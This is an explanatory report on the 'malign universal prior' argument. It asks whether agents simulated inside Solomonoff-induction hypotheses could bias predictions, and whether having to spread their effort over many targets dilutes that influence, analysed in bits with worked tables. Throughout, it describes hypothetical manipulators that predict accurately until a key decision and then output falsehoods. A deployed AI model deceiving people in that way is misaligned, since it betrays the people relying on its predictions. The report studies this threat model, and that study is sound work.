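# Whether manipulators of the universal prior are weakened by having to spread their influence over many predictors

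## How could agents inside a predictor's hypotheses influence its predictions?

The universal prior is a probability distribution over strings of bits. It gives every finite string some probability, and it gives a string that a short program can produce more than one that only long programs can. Ray Solomonoff published the idea in 1964 as a general method of prediction. Given everything observed so far, encoded as bits, the prior yields a probability for the next bit. Many authors call it the Solomonoff prior and call prediction with it Solomonoff induction.

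In a 2016 blog post, *What does the universal prior actually look like?*, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that these predictions would be open to manipulation. Some of the programs compute entire universes, and some of those universes contain intelligent life that might try to bias what the prior predicts. Christiano calls agents that have preferences and act on them "consequentialists"; this report calls those that try to bias the prior "manipulators". A common objection is that manipulators cannot tell which predictor, if any, is using their output, so they have to spread their effort over a vast number of prediction problems and have almost no effect on any one of them. Whether this objection holds depends on the relative sizes of several quantities, all measured in bits.

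### How the prior predicts

Take a universal machine, which for this purpose is a programming language able to express any computation, with its programs written in binary. Feed it random bits, one coin flip at a time. A particular program of length L turns up with probability 2^(−L). The universal prior of a string x is the probability that the machine, fed in this way, prints something that begins with x:

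M(x) = the sum of 2^(−length(p)) over all programs p whose output begins with x

(The sum leaves out programs with superfluous bits at the end.) In *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) point out that one extra bit halves a program's contribution, and n extra bits divide it by 2^n. A second definition, which *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) uses, mixes hypotheses that give probabilities for the next bit instead of naming it. Their weights shrink with description length in the same way. The two definitions agree up to a constant factor.

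Given data x, the predictor's probability that a 1 comes next is M(x1)/M(x). To get this, it discards every program whose output conflicts with x, then calculates the share of the remaining weight that belongs to programs that print a 1 next.

A toy version of the predictor has only three programs. The first prints zeros forever, the second prints ten zeros and then ones, and the third alternates 0 and 1. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) gives Python code for the first two. The programs have made-up lengths of 5, 12 and 7 bits, respectively.

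| Output | Length | Weight | Share at the start | Share after 00 | Share after ten zeros and a one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros for ever | 5 bits | 1/32 | 79.5% | 99.2% | 0% |
| 0101… | 7 bits | 1/128 | 19.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Ten zeros, then ones | 12 bits | 1/4096 | 0.6% | 0.8% | 100% |

The second zero eliminates the alternating program. The next eight zeros change nothing because both remaining programs print them, so just before the eleventh bit the predictor still assigns a probability of only 0.8% to a 1. Data separate two hypotheses only where their predictions differ, so a program that agrees with the truth for a long time and then departs from it keeps its full relative weight until it departs.

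A probability can be expressed in bits as minus its base-2 logarithm, so ten extra bits make something about a thousand times less likely. If two programs have both matched all the data, the odds favor the shorter one by 2 to the power of the difference in their lengths. In the toy case the difference is 7 bits, so the odds are 128 to 1. If a hypothesis only gave the data some probability, we add that probability, in bits, to the hypothesis's length. Manipulators who divide their effort among many predictors have more bits added at this step, because they give any one predictor's data only a share of their probability.

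Each machine has its own universal prior, because program lengths depend on the machine. Neth contrasts a natural machine with a "gruesome" one, on which ten zeros followed by ones is the simpler sequence, and Rathmanner and Hutter note that for any string, some machine has a one-bit program that prints it. A program written for one machine will run on another if an interpreter is put in front of it, so switching machines lengthens a string's shortest program by at most the length of the interpreter. That length is the same for every string, but it need not be small.

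### Christiano's argument

In Christiano's example, someone in 2020 builds a camera for an AI system, converts its feed into bits, conditions the universal prior on them, and uses the resulting predictions to make economically significant decisions. Those predictions depend on which programs have the most weight after the conditioning.

Christiano starts from the claim that very short programs can compute whole universes. The prior doesn't depend on running time, so a program gets no less weight for needing an enormous number of steps. Christiano expects Turing machines (the simplest standard model of a computer) with only two to four internal states can probably produce physics rich enough for life.

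In *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, a summary and defence of the argument, Mark Xu (2020) tries to quantify this using Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule. Programmers competing to write the shortest code have fitted the game into 6, 32, 39 or 96 bytes, depending on the language. Xu uses the smallest figure, arguing that manipulators can concentrate on predictors whose machines favour their universe. Xu then adds about 8 bytes for a starting pattern and 2 for a rule that reads bits out, for a total of perhaps 16 bytes, or 128 bits, within a range of 10 to 1,000 bytes. The starting pattern is the weakest part of the estimate, because Xu extrapolates from a ten-cell pattern that grows without limit and a twelve-cell pattern that copies itself in a related game, both of which are very far from intelligent life.

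If life arises, Christiano argues that, given long enough, it will probably spread until agents with goals control most of what happens in their universe. The program also needs an output channel, a rule that turns events in the universe into output bits. It might read one particular cell at regular intervals. Xu gives a more fanciful example set in our own universe, where the rule is to print a bit every hour from the year 2100, a 1 if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon and a 0 otherwise. Anyone who could move the iron could choose the output. A rule that long would carry very little weight in the prior, but inhabitants could also choose the output of a simple channel if they can get control of it.

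Next, some civilizations discover that their physics is simple. They infer that a short program computes their universe, and that their own behaviour therefore contributes to the universal prior. If someone elsewhere makes decisions with that prior, whoever controls part of it can influence those decisions. Xu suggests that outsiders would be especially tempted to influence the choice of which program to write and run next, because the chosen program might bring them into existence.

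In a passage that the blogger nostalgebraist quotes in *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument*, Christiano describes the agents searching the universes they care about for spots where someone uses a favourable version of the prior to make important decisions. They would "pick one of those spots at random", favouring the more important ones, and output their best prediction of the bits that will arrive there. They would also have to guess which output channel to use. They would predict as accurately as they can at first, so that their program is not eliminated along with less accurate ones, and then output something false when a decision they care about comes up.

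Christiano's argument does not require most civilizations to behave like this. If one in a thousand does, the penalty is 10 bits, and if one in a hundred does, it is about 7. This makes the argument hard to refute by appealing to what sensible agents would want, because a sceptic has to show that the behaviour is astronomically rare, not just odd.

Christiano concludes that manipulators probably make up the largest part of the prior wherever someone uses it for a meaningful decision. Excluding programs that do nothing interesting, he puts their initial weight at more than one in a million or one in a billion, which is 20 to 30 bits. Xu's figure of 16 bytes is 128 bits, about a hundred more. The two figures do not measure quite the same thing, and neither has a firm basis, but a gap that large shows how uncertain these quantities are. The manipulators' influence depends on their weight relative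 to that of the correct explanation, not on their absolute weight.

### Why the correct explanation is not cheap

The honest hypothesis is the program that computes the predictor's own universe and outputs what the predictor's sensor reads. A malign hypothesis is a program that computes a universe with manipulators in it and outputs what they write. One would expect the honest hypothesis to get much more weight, because it describes the universe the data actually comes from, while a malign hypothesis goes through a different one.

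A program can sometimes be shorter, though, if it works by running code in another language. Xu invents a programming language, python^10, in which the programmer has to type every letter ten times, except inside quotation marks. The language keeps Python's "exec" command, which runs quoted text as code. For nearly any task, the shortest python^10 program is therefore an ordinary Python program in quotation marks, preceded by "exec" with each letter typed ten times. If the designer had built some safety property into python^10 that Python lacks, the shortest programs would bypass it.

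Xu then lists ways to predict what a certain person will type next. A program could simulate the person and the surrounding room, the whole Earth, the whole universe from its beginning, or another universe whose inhabitants simulate ours. The room is the smallest of these but probably not the shortest to describe, since its starting state contains a huge number of particular facts. The universe may have begun in a simple state, in which case a short program can compute all of it. But the program must output one person's typing, so it also has to specify where in the universe to find it.

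Christiano makes the same point about the camera. The honest hypothesis has to specify the laws of physics, how this camera turns light into bits, where it is, how it moves and when the recording starts. The laws of physics don't single out the camera, so the hypothesis needs extra bits to locate it. Even picking one location from a trillion equally simple candidates takes about 40 bits, and a universe has far more than a trillion locations.

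*Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* quotes at length a comment in which Wei Dai breaks each program's length into parts. The honest program's length is the sum of three lengths: the physics, the starting conditions given that physics, and a pointer to the planet where the prediction takes place. Wei Dai's manipulators rebuild the predictor's world inside their own and interfere with the copy at crucial moments, a somewhat different method from writing bits into a channel. The length of their program is likewise the sum of the physics, their own starting conditions, and a pointer to the copy. Wei Dai assumes for simplicity that both universes have the same physics, so the difference in length depends only on the starting conditions and the pointers.

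This shows that the honest hypothesis also takes many bits to specify, though it doesn't make the malign hypothesis any shorter. A malign hypothesis only has to take fewer bits in total than the honest one. If it were 20 bits shorter and both had matched the data so far, it would have about a million times the weight.

### Why waiting to deceive adds no length

A natural objection is that a program that predicts correctly for a million bits and then predicts falsely must contain everything in the correct program, plus an instruction to switch. It is therefore longer and has less weight than the correct program. The toy example supports this, since the program that prints ten zeros and then ones needs a counter that the all-zeros program does not.

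Xu answers that the malign hypothesis consists of some physics, a starting state and a reading rule, with no such instruction. The agents evolve when the program runs, and they decide for themselves to be accurate until inaccuracy benefits them. Their decision follows from the physics, like everything else in their universe, so nobody has to write it into the program. Removing the deception would make the program longer, because something would have to be added to stop the agents.

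A plan to deceive the predictor seems to add nothing to the length of the program in which it happens, but the need for such a plan does make manipulation less probable. Of all the short programs that compute inhabited universes, only some fraction will contain a civilization that deceives this predictor at this moment. That fraction corresponds to a penalty in bits, and Christiano's allowance of 7 or 10 bits for unusual motives covers part of it.

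The well-known guarantees about the universal prior do not rule out the deception either. Rathmanner and Hutter show that if some program of K bits generates a sequence, the probabilities that the predictor places on the wrong next bit add up to at most about 0.693 times K over the whole infinite sequence. If K is 1,000, the total can reach about 693, and a single completely confident mistake adds 1. In the discussion below *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, one commenter cites a bound of this kind as a reason for trust, and another replies that a program with goals could wait any length of time before making its false prediction. Both have a point, because the bound limits the total error but not when it occurs.

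When the true bit arrives after the false prediction, the malign program loses its weight, just as the all-zeros program does in the last column of the table. Manipulators therefore lose their influence by using it, but by then someone has acted on the prediction.

### An argument about an ideal

Nobody runs the universal prior, because computing M(x) would require knowing whether each program still running will ever print x, and no general procedure can determine that. Rathmanner and Hutter follow Solomonoff in treating the prior as a "gold standard", much as a search through every possible game of chess defines perfect play even though no chess computer could carry it out. Real systems use approximations. *Learning Universal Predictors* mentions the speed prior, which also penalizes long running times, and context tree weighting, which considers a much narrower class of hypotheses.

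nostalgebraist thinks this damages Christiano's argument from the inside. The manipulators live in a computable universe, so they cannot run the exact prior or simulate anyone who does. The predictors they can study use some practical substitute, and a practical substitute would favour fast programs. A program that has to compute a universe, wait for life to evolve there and then wait for it to simulate other universes is about as slow as programs get. On this view the manipulators can influence the exact prior but cannot find out what influence they want, while the methods they can understand would give them almost no weight.

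A commenter replies that one can understand a process well enough to influence it without reproducing it. For example, one of ten experts advising a government can guess which signals officials will trust and send those signals, without building a second government. Theorists also often work with idealized models and correct for the differences afterwards. nostalgebraist answers that some idealizations leave out what matters, as when a model of airflow omits the thin layer of air next to a wing. The commenter's example shows that influence without duplication is possible, but Christiano's manipulators also need someone to make important decisions with a method that ignores running time, and the example does not show that anyone would.

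Another commenter on *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* proposes limiting the ideal itself by considering only programs up to a certain length and running time. The result is computable and keeps a version of the error bound. But a further commenter points out that our own universe takes so much computation that a time limit will usually exclude it too. A cut-off strict enough to remove the manipulators' universe would then tend to remove the honest hypothesis as well.

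## Why would such agents have to spread their influence, and what does that cost them?

A malign hypothesis can influence a prediction only if it has matched all of the predictor's data up to that point. The manipulators therefore have to output the correct data before they output anything false, but they cannot see that data. A program in the universal prior gets no input apart from the random bits that make it up, so nothing the predictor observes reaches the manipulators' universe. They have to work out what a predictor elsewhere might be observing.

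Manipulators could have a huge number of targets, where a target is one particular data sequence fed to one particular predictor. One target might be a camera feed in one universe, and another might be a series of market prices in a different universe. If the manipulators output the camera feed, the data will rule out their program wherever someone is predicting the prices. They can cover both only by dividing their effort, and with enough targets hardly any effort will go to each. The honest hypothesis for the camera feed loses some weight because it has to specify the camera, but it doesn't have to share its weight with the market prices. According to the dilution objection, it will therefore have far more weight than the manipulators in almost every case where someone uses the prior.

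### What the manipulators do not know

Manipulators are ignorant of at least three things, and dilution comes from only one of them.

Such agents have to spread their influence because they don't know which program computes them. Many programs, in many languages, can compute the same universe, and its inhabitants would notice no difference. In a later forum exchange, Christiano imagined a civilization discovering that a Turing machine with 22 states would reproduce its physics. Even then, the civilization couldn't tell whether it lived in that machine or in some other simple structure with the same dynamics.

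The manipulators also don't know their output channel. Two programs can compute identical universes but read bits from different places in them, and nothing that happens inside a universe depends on where the bits are read. How well manipulators could guess the channel is a separate problem. For now, the bits they lose by guessing count toward the bits needed to specify them.

What causes dilution is that they do not know which predictor will use their output, or what data that predictor will have. This problem would remain even if they somehow learned their program and their channel. Everyone who uses the same version of the universal prior considers the same programs, so all of these predictors consider the manipulators' output. There is no single true reader for the manipulators to discover. They have one sequence of bits to offer on that channel, and each predictor will discard it unless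 it matches that predictor's own data. (If two predictors have identical data, one output matches both until the data diverge, but camera feeds that run to a million bits will rarely be identical.)

Commenters on Xu's post raised this problem in several forms. One pointed out that the prior is a general-purpose tool. Someone might use it on 64-bit strings to check a random number generator, which an alien would have no obvious reason to bias. A string has no meaning until someone applies it, so the commenter thought it senseless to make a string more probable without knowing the application. Xu answered that manipulators would model the decisions people make with the prior, and so would know how those people interpret the string. Decisions that control a lot of resources, such as which programs to run or whether to interfere with alien life, would be worth modelling.

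This addresses the meaning of the string but not dilution. Even if manipulators knew exactly what each of a trillion predictors would do with a given string, they might still be unable to write one string that suits every predictor.

Another commenter asked how manipulators would know in which direction to push. Their universe is simple, so many outsiders presumably compute identical copies of it, each to answer a different question that calls for a different manipulation. The agents seemed to this commenter more "blindly mischievous" than malign. Xu replied that they could randomly choose which outsider to exploit, since a hundredth of the resources is better than none.

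Xu compared the manipulators' position to Newcomb's problem. In this puzzle, a being simulates you to predict whether you will take one box or two, and puts a million dollars in the first box only if it expects you to leave the second. Your simulated copy decides as you do, so your way of deciding affects what is in the box. Likewise, how the manipulators choose to act can affect the outsiders who compute them. The commenter accepted that choosing an outsider at random would make sense.

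Xu's second reply concedes that manipulators have to spread their effort, and suggests that they can withstand the resulting loss of influence. With a hundred targets they probably can, because a one-in-a-hundred share means a loss of about 7 bits. But nobody has established that there are a hundred targets rather than a trillion, or 2^100. We need to know how the loss grows with the number of targets, and how large a loss the manipulators can withstand.

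### The price in bits

Let C be the manipulator cost, which is the number of bits needed to specify a universe with manipulators, an output channel they control, and their decision to use it. All the programs that fit this description then have a combined weight of 2^(−C). Let q(x) be the share of this weight that goes to target x. The manipulators' weight on x is

2^(−C) × q(x)

We can express q(x) in bits too. The dilution cost is D = log2(1/q(x)), which for N equal targets is simply log2 N. If the honest hypothesis for x takes K bits, it has a weight of 2^(−K), so the manipulators have more weight than the honest hypothesis only if

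C + D < K

In the later exchange, Christiano uses the same measure, the base-2 logarithm of the number of predictions that manipulators want to influence.

Manipulators can divide their weight among many targets even though running the same program twice always gives the same output. The machine reads random bits, and one way to divide the weight is for a program to pass some of these bits on to the universe it computes. Suppose the manipulators use 50 such bits to choose among 2^50 targets. The complete program that produces any one target then consists of C bits for the manipulators, followed by the 50 bits that lead them to choose that target. Those 50 extra bits of program length are the loss from dilution. Alternatively, many civilizations in different programs might each choose a single target. Then q(x) is the share of their combined weight that belongs to the civilizations that chose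 x.

Before any data arrive, the manipulators' programs together have the full weight of 2^(−C). Each observation then eliminates programs aimed at other targets, until only a share q(x) of that weight is left. After that, more data, such as a longer camera feed, do not dilute the manipulators' weight any further, provided they can keep predicting the target correctly.

Manipulators as a group would be just as diluted if each civilization put all its effort into one target, an option that one of Christiano's critics considered in the same exchange. Each civilization would gain a strong hold on the predictor it chose. But if there are about a hundred candidates and civilizations in different universes choose differently, only about 1% of them will choose any given predictor, so their combined influence on it is still reduced by the same 7 bits.

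Manipulators have to spread their influence to some extent because probabilities sum to one. A single output can't match two targets with different data, so any probability they give to one target is unavailable for the other. Writing to several output channels at once doesn't avoid this, because a program that reads a different channel is a different program with its own share of the weight. Xu makes a related point using the no free lunch theorem. No prediction method does better than the universal prior across all possible sources of data, so manipulators cannot predict well, and thereby gain influence, in every possible world.

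If the list of targets is infinite, manipulators cannot divide their effort equally, because any fixed positive share, however small, would add up to more than one after enough targets. They have to favour some targets over others. They could give half their effort to the first target, a quarter to the second, an eighth to the third and so on, which puts a penalty of n bits on target number n. They could also make the shares shrink more slowly, in proportion to 1/n². The penalty on target number n is then about 2 × log2(n) + 0.7 bits, which is only about 100 bits for the quadrillionth target.

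So the manipulators can still influence some targets even when there are infinitely many. But they need some way of ranking the targets, and they will have almost no influence on the ones far enough down the list.

### A worked example

Suppose the honest hypothesis takes 150 bits and the manipulator cost is 60 bits. Both numbers are invented, as is the assumption that manipulators divide their effort equally. The table's last column gives the malign hypothesis's share of the probability when the honest hypothesis is its only competitor.

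| Number of targets | Dilution cost D | C + D | Compared with K = 150 | Malign share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 bits | 60 bits | Malign wins by 90 bits | Almost 100% |
| 2^50 (about a quadrillion) | 50 bits | 110 bits | Malign wins by 40 bits | Almost 100% |
| 2^80 | 80 bits | 140 bits | Malign wins by 10 bits | 99.9% |
| 2^90 | 90 bits | 150 bits | Tie | 50% |
| 2^100 (about 10^30) | 100 bits | 160 bits | Malign loses by 10 bits | 0.1% |

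With 2^50 targets, each gets less than a quadrillionth of the manipulators' effort, yet on each of them the malign hypothesis has about a trillion times the weight of the honest one. Only this ratio matters, even though both weights are minute on any one target. That answers the commenter who raised the random number generator, who also doubted that a civilization would go to so much trouble to shift our priors "infinitesimally".

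The penalty for spreading influence over many targets grows only with the logarithm of their number. Going from a million targets to a trillion adds only 20 bits. The existence of countless predictors therefore doesn't by itself show that manipulators fail. In this example, the honest hypothesis would outweigh the manipulators' only if there were more than 2^90 (about 10^27) equal targets.

The manipulators' influence falls off abruptly around that point. Christiano makes a similar observation about civilizations that decide at random whether to attempt manipulation. If they have a thousand times the weight of the honest hypothesis, they have 99.9% of the probability, and if they halve their weight they still have 99.8%. Manipulators who far outweigh the honest hypothesis can take on many more targets and lose almost no influence. But once their weight has fallen to about that of the honest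 hypothesis, doubling the number of targets a few more times leaves them with very little.

In Christiano's original argument, manipulators divide their effort by trying to reproduce the distribution of data across all the places where someone uses the prior to make an important decision. On average over those places, no other distribution gives the data a higher log probability. For example, if there are two targets and one comes up three times as often as the other, dividing effort 3 to 1 loses an average of 0.81 bits to dilution, while dividing it equally loses 1 bit.

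But manipulators would sometimes accept a higher average loss of influence to win on some targets. If they divided their influence equally among 2^100 targets, they would lose by 10 bits on every one. If they instead ignored all but 2^80 of the targets, they would win by 10 bits on each of those and have no influence on the others. About one predictor in a million would then get manipulated predictions. For this to work, civilizations that cannot communicate would all have to choose the same 2^80 targets. If each chose its own at random, their combined influence would again be spread over all 2^100.

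The manipulators can win on fewer than 2^90 targets of this kind, because each win requires more than 2^(−90) of their effort. In general, they can win on fewer than 2^(K−C) targets whose honest hypotheses take K bits, however they divide their effort.

The objection is strongest if manipulators have no way of narrowing down the targets. In an earlier discussion of Christiano's argument, one commenter reasoned that an agent who wants to deceive us about a particular sequence must have that sequence as its goal, and that specifying the goal should take about as many bits as specifying the sequence honestly. Dilution then adds about K bits, and the malign hypothesis takes C + K bits in total. That is C bits more than the honest hypothesis takes, for every target and whatever C and K are. In the example, the difference is 60 bits, which makes the malign hypothesis about a billion billion times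 less likely than the honest one.

The commenter's program has to single out its target from all possible sequences. Manipulators who could exclude most sequences would lose fewer than K bits to dilution, and they would come out ahead if this saved them more than C bits. In the example, they would have to cut the dilution loss from 150 bits to below 90.

### Is there room for all the targets?

Another commenter on Xu's post argued that manipulators in small worlds "run out of room" when they try to interfere with larger ones. If they reason their way to a situation they want to interfere with, its description cannot be too complicated. If they instead simulate as many worlds as possible and interfere with all of them, there are too many larger worlds to cover, and most predictors will escape. The commenter allowed that agents who coordinated might manipulate a very small fraction of worlds,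 but thought this would be hard and would matter only to those worlds.

In terms of probability, the limit is 2^(K−C) targets. A number of targets far above this limit would support the commenter, but a number below it would not. We can't tell which is the case just from there being more long programs than short ones, because most long programs don't contain anyone making decisions with the universal prior.

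The manipulators could also run out of computing power. They have to predict a target's data before they can manipulate it, which may require them to simulate many universes, find the predictors in them and work out what those predictors observe. A world that takes few bits to describe might still have vast resources. When a sceptic in a 2018 discussion raised how much computing power these simulations would need, Christiano replied that not all small universes have to be able to run them, and that it would be enough if some inhabitants of very large universes cared about what happens in small ones.

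Christiano acknowledged as a serious difficulty that an exact simulation of history would sometimes predict the data significantly better than an approximate one, but would take a great deal of computation. If the manipulators can't run exact simulations, they will predict worse than the honest hypothesis and lose bits with each new stretch of data. Christiano accepted that the prior might therefore be harmless once conditioned on real data. This loss of bits comes on top of C + D, and unlike the loss from dilution, it can keep growing.

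A related dispute, under *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument*, is over whether manipulators could understand a predictor without being able to run it. One participant accepts that a malign hypothesis has to run a more efficient algorithm than the predictor that contains it, but replies that algorithms for the same problem nearly always differ in efficiency. This leaves open how many predictors manipulators could study with the computing power they have.

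A reviewer of Xu's post doubted that the argument holds up, and wrote that a purely verbal argument makes it hard to tell how many manipulators there are and how many people use the universal prior to make decisions. The reviewer asked for at least an attempt to estimate how many universes full of manipulators there are among programs shorter than some length m, and how many such decision-makers there are among programs shorter than some length n, or an illustration of what goes wrong when one tries.

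Both counts affect the comparison between C + D and K. Additional universes with manipulators reduce C, because their weights add up. About a thousand universes at 70 bits each have the same combined weight as one at 60 bits. Additional people using the prior increase the number of targets, and therefore the dilution. The two counts are probably related, since anyone who uses the prior needs a universe that allows enormous computations. The reviewer suggested that the manipulators and the people they want to manipulate might even live in the same programs. Then we could learn little about the dilution from the length of the programs, because a single universe could contain any number of predictors.

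*Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* uses the name Predictoria for a civilization that makes the predictions and Adversaria for one that simulates such civilizations in order to interfere. The malign prior argument works only if civilizations like Adversaria don't have much less combined weight than those like Predictoria. The passage assumes that they don't, because a civilization advanced enough to be a Predictoria is fairly likely to become an Adversaria later. Some never will, by choice or because something prevents them, but by the passage's reasoning the large number of simulations that each Adversaria runs should more than make up for this.

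Running more simulations helps an Adversaria because it gives programs more places to read the same data from. But an Adversaria that wants to deceive many predictors has to divide its simulations among them. If it runs a trillion simulations and has a trillion equally important targets, each target gets one simulation.

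## Does the honest hypothesis pay the same cost?

The main reply to the dilution objection is that singling out a target takes bits for the honest hypothesis as well as for manipulators, so most of the penalty cancels. The objection counts this penalty only against manipulators. Manipulators who divide their effort among 2^100 equally simple cameras lose 100 bits on each one, but the honest hypothesis has to specify the right camera, which also takes 100 bits.

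### What it costs to find the sensor

Hutter (2009), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, argues that a theory of the whole world predicts nothing until it specifies where the observer is. In one of Hutter's examples, the theory is a program that writes the binary numbers in order: 1, 10, 11, 100 and so on. Every finite string of bits appears somewhere in the output, so if a finite string can record our universe, this very short program describes everything we will ever see. But to predict anything with it, we would have to know our position in the output, and stating that position takes about as many bits as writing out the record itself.

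Less extreme theories also need extra bits to specify where we are, but fewer. Hutter describes how astronomy moved the Earth from the centre of the world to one of eight planets, around one of billions of stars, in one of billions of galaxies. Each step improved the theory of the universe but increased the information needed to specify our location. Choosing one planet out of eight takes 3 bits, and choosing one star or galaxy out of a billion takes about 30. The honest hypothesis has to specify all of these choices and then the camera.

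In the 2018 discussion, a sceptic argued that manipulators have to guess the right universe, the right random events within it and the right place to read from. The sceptic didn't see how intelligence could help them, since they observe nothing of the outside world. Christiano answered that the universal prior's weight is spread over the same possibilities. Suppose manipulators picked programs at random, with the same weights that the prior gives them, and copied their output. They would match a predictor's data as often as the prior does. This wouldn't gain them much, because they control only a share 2^(−C) of the prior, about one part in a billion billion if C is 60 bits. But spreading their influence over many predictors would not weaken them further.

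The manipulators can do better by throwing away guesses that don't interest them. If one guess in 2^S leads to a predictor they care about, and they keep guessing until they get one, they multiply their probability of hitting each such predictor by 2^S. The discarded guesses take computing time, but that doesn't reduce a program's weight in the universal prior. Christiano claimed that 2^S is probably larger than 2^C, the factor by which the manipulators start out behind. The sceptic doubted that they could tell which guesses lead to someone using the prior, since no general procedure can determine what an arbitrary program will eventually do. Christiano had explicitly set computing limits aside.

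### Two forms of one equation

The critic in the later exchange, AI safety researcher Michael Cohen, put the cancellation in terms of bits. Manipulators have to pay for successful control of an output, and then for specifying the camera on Earth, minus whatever they save by the anthropic update (considering only predictors whose version of the prior favours the manipulators' universe and whose decisions matter). Their rival has to specify the camera too. Cohen therefore crossed the camera off both sides. (Cohen's rival also got a saving, because Cohen had in mind a program that makes the anthropic update without any agents. The honest hypothesis gets no such saving.)

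Christiano preferred to take the logarithm of the number of predictions the manipulators want to influence. He found it "tricky" to think of this "rather small" number as the difference between two giant ones.

They were describing the same quantity. Let the targeting saving, S, be the number of bits by which the dilution cost falls below the full cost of the honest hypothesis:

D = K − S

Christiano estimates D directly, by counting predictions. Cohen starts from K and subtracts S. The malign hypothesis has a weight of 2^(−C−D) on the target and the honest hypothesis has 2^(−K), so the odds of malign to honest are

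2^(K − C − D) = 2^(S − C)

The manipulators win if the targeting saving is larger than the manipulator cost. This condition no longer includes the length of the camera's specification, and it depends on the number of targets only through S.

In the worked example, the honest hypothesis takes 150 bits and the manipulators take 60. The table adds a case in which the honest hypothesis takes many more bits.

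| Honest cost K | Dilution cost D | Saving S | S − C, with C = 60 | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 bits | 50 bits | 100 bits | +40 bits | About a trillion to 1 for malign |
| 150 bits | 100 bits | 50 bits | −10 bits | About 1,000 to 1 for honest |
| 150 bits | 150 bits | 0 bits | −60 bits | About a billion billion to 1 for honest |
| 1,000 bits | 900 bits | 100 bits | +40 bits | About a trillion to 1 for malign |

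In the last row, manipulators have 2^900 equal targets (a 271-digit number) and still win as easily as they do with a quadrillion targets in the first row. The honest hypothesis in the last row has to pick its sensor out of even more possible sources. The third row is the earlier case of manipulators who can't narrow down their targets at all.

Which form is more useful depends on what we can estimate. If we know K only as a million bits, give or take a thousand, we can't find a dilution penalty of 50 bits by subtracting from it. We don't need a precise K if we can count the targets and the count is small, but Christiano only assumes that the number is "rather small". Without a count, Cohen's form has the advantage that S can be interpreted on its own. Cohen described it as minus the logarithm of the probability that a string drawn from the prior is important to decision-makers in important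 worlds. If important targets make up a thousandth of the honest hypotheses' combined weight, S is about 10 bits, however many targets there are.

Manipulators will care about some important predictors more than others. In the later exchange, Christiano imagined them sampling civilizations at random and then reweighting by how much they would value corrupting each prediction and how strongly that predictor's prior favours their universe. Let a(x) be this extra factor for target x, so that manipulators give x a share of effort proportional to 2^(−K) × a(x). The saving on x is then

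S(x) = log2 (a(x) / average of a over all possible data sources)

where the average weights each source by 2^(−K). A target with a thousand times the average factor has a saving of 10 bits. A target with less than the average factor has a negative saving, so manipulators do worse there than if they had picked programs at random.

By the end of the exchange, Christiano and Cohen had more or less agreed on the condition. Christiano proposed comparing the probability of sampling an output channel that manipulators control with the probability of sampling an important prediction. If the first is higher, manipulators control every important prediction. If the second is higher, they might take over a few predictions, but only a tiny fraction unless the two probabilities are very close. Cohen said this seemed about right. The first probability is 2^(−C), and if only honest hypotheses produce the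 important predictions, the second is 2^(−S). Cohen's agent-free program, if it is short enough, would raise the second probability. They still disagreed about the size of each probability.

### A saving that is easy to count twice

In another discussion of the argument, Christiano supposed, for illustration, that one string in a quadrillion is important to influence. Manipulators would then save the logarithm of a quadrillion, or about 50 bits, which would leave them 10 bits short in the example. Christiano also pointed out that both the honest and the malign hypothesis have to specify a universe that can support life, so the bits needed for that cancel out.

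Both points are right, but they overlap. Suppose, for illustration, that universes with life make up 2^(−30) of the prior. Manipulators save 30 bits by ignoring the lifeless universes, but they also need about 30 bits to exist, since their own universe must have life. The two amounts cancel. We could describe this as a saving of 30 bits in S or as a reduction of 30 bits in C, but doing both would credit the manipulators with 30 bits they don't have.

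So ignoring lifeless universes only makes up for the prior probability that the manipulators' hypothesis loses by requiring an inhabited universe. The hypothesis loses more because the manipulators must also control an output channel and be inclined to use it. To make up for that, they need few of the inhabitants of other universes to make important decisions with a suitable version of the prior. The fewer there are, the more probability the manipulators gain by ignoring everyone else.

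In *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, Cole Wyeth describes initially rejecting the argument because the bits needed for the pointer cancel. A program that computes Adversaria, the simulating civilization, has to point to one planet in Predictoria, the predicting one, and the honest hypothesis has to point to the same planet. Adversaria's physics then seems only to add bits. Wyeth later noticed that Adversaria would care only about decision-makers, so it would get most of the pointer without extra bits. Under the universal prior, the observations could have come from the inside of a star or from a random dust cloud, so the honest hypothesis needs extra bits to specify that they come from a sensor on a robot or attached to a brain.

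Wyeth couldn't tell whether those bits outnumber the ones needed for Adversaria's physics, but thought any excess must be small. Intelligent life spreads throughout Adversaria's universe, so a program that has already specified that universe should need few further bits to describe "intelligence". This fits the cancellation of life against life. Manipulators can't save many more bits by looking only for intelligent life than it takes to specify a universe that contains it.

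The honest hypothesis needs bits to specify the sensor because the universal prior's hypotheses describe one stream of observations. A reviewer of *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* thinks this causes the problem. Each hypothesis needs "bridge rules" that connect the laws of physics to what the predictor observes, and malign hypotheses need fewer bits for them. The reviewer favours infra-Bayesian physicalism, in which hypotheses describe the world without such rules. Malign hypotheses would still exist, but the reviewer expects them to lose their "astronomical" advantage because they explain nothing about the laws of physics that the true hypothesis leaves unexplained.

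Another commenter agreed that this removes one of the manipulators' advantages but doubted that it removes enough. For example, a cautious predictor might refuse to act when its leading hypotheses disagree. This works only if the honest hypothesis is within about 30 bits of the malign one. Otherwise, the honest hypothesis's probability falls below one in a billion, which is too low for the predictor to take the disagreement into account.

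### Why spreading doesn't hurt on average

In Christiano's original plan, manipulators match q, the distribution of data across all the important uses of the prior, with more important uses weighted more heavily. If data come from q, no predictor has a better expected log score than q itself. (A predictor's log score on a string is the logarithm of the probability it gave that string, so every lost bit lowers the score by 1.)

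Mathematicians call this result Gibbs' inequality. It follows from the fact that ln t is never more than t − 1. Let r be any rival distribution, and sum over all strings x that q gives a positive probability:

Σ q(x) ln(r(x)/q(x)) ≤ Σ q(x) (r(x)/q(x) − 1) = Σ r(x) − Σ q(x) ≤ 1 − 1 = 0

The left-hand side is the rival's expected score minus q's, in natural logarithms. It is never positive, so the rival can't do better, and it is zero only if r and q are identical. The rival's shortfall, converted to bits, is the divergence of r from q.

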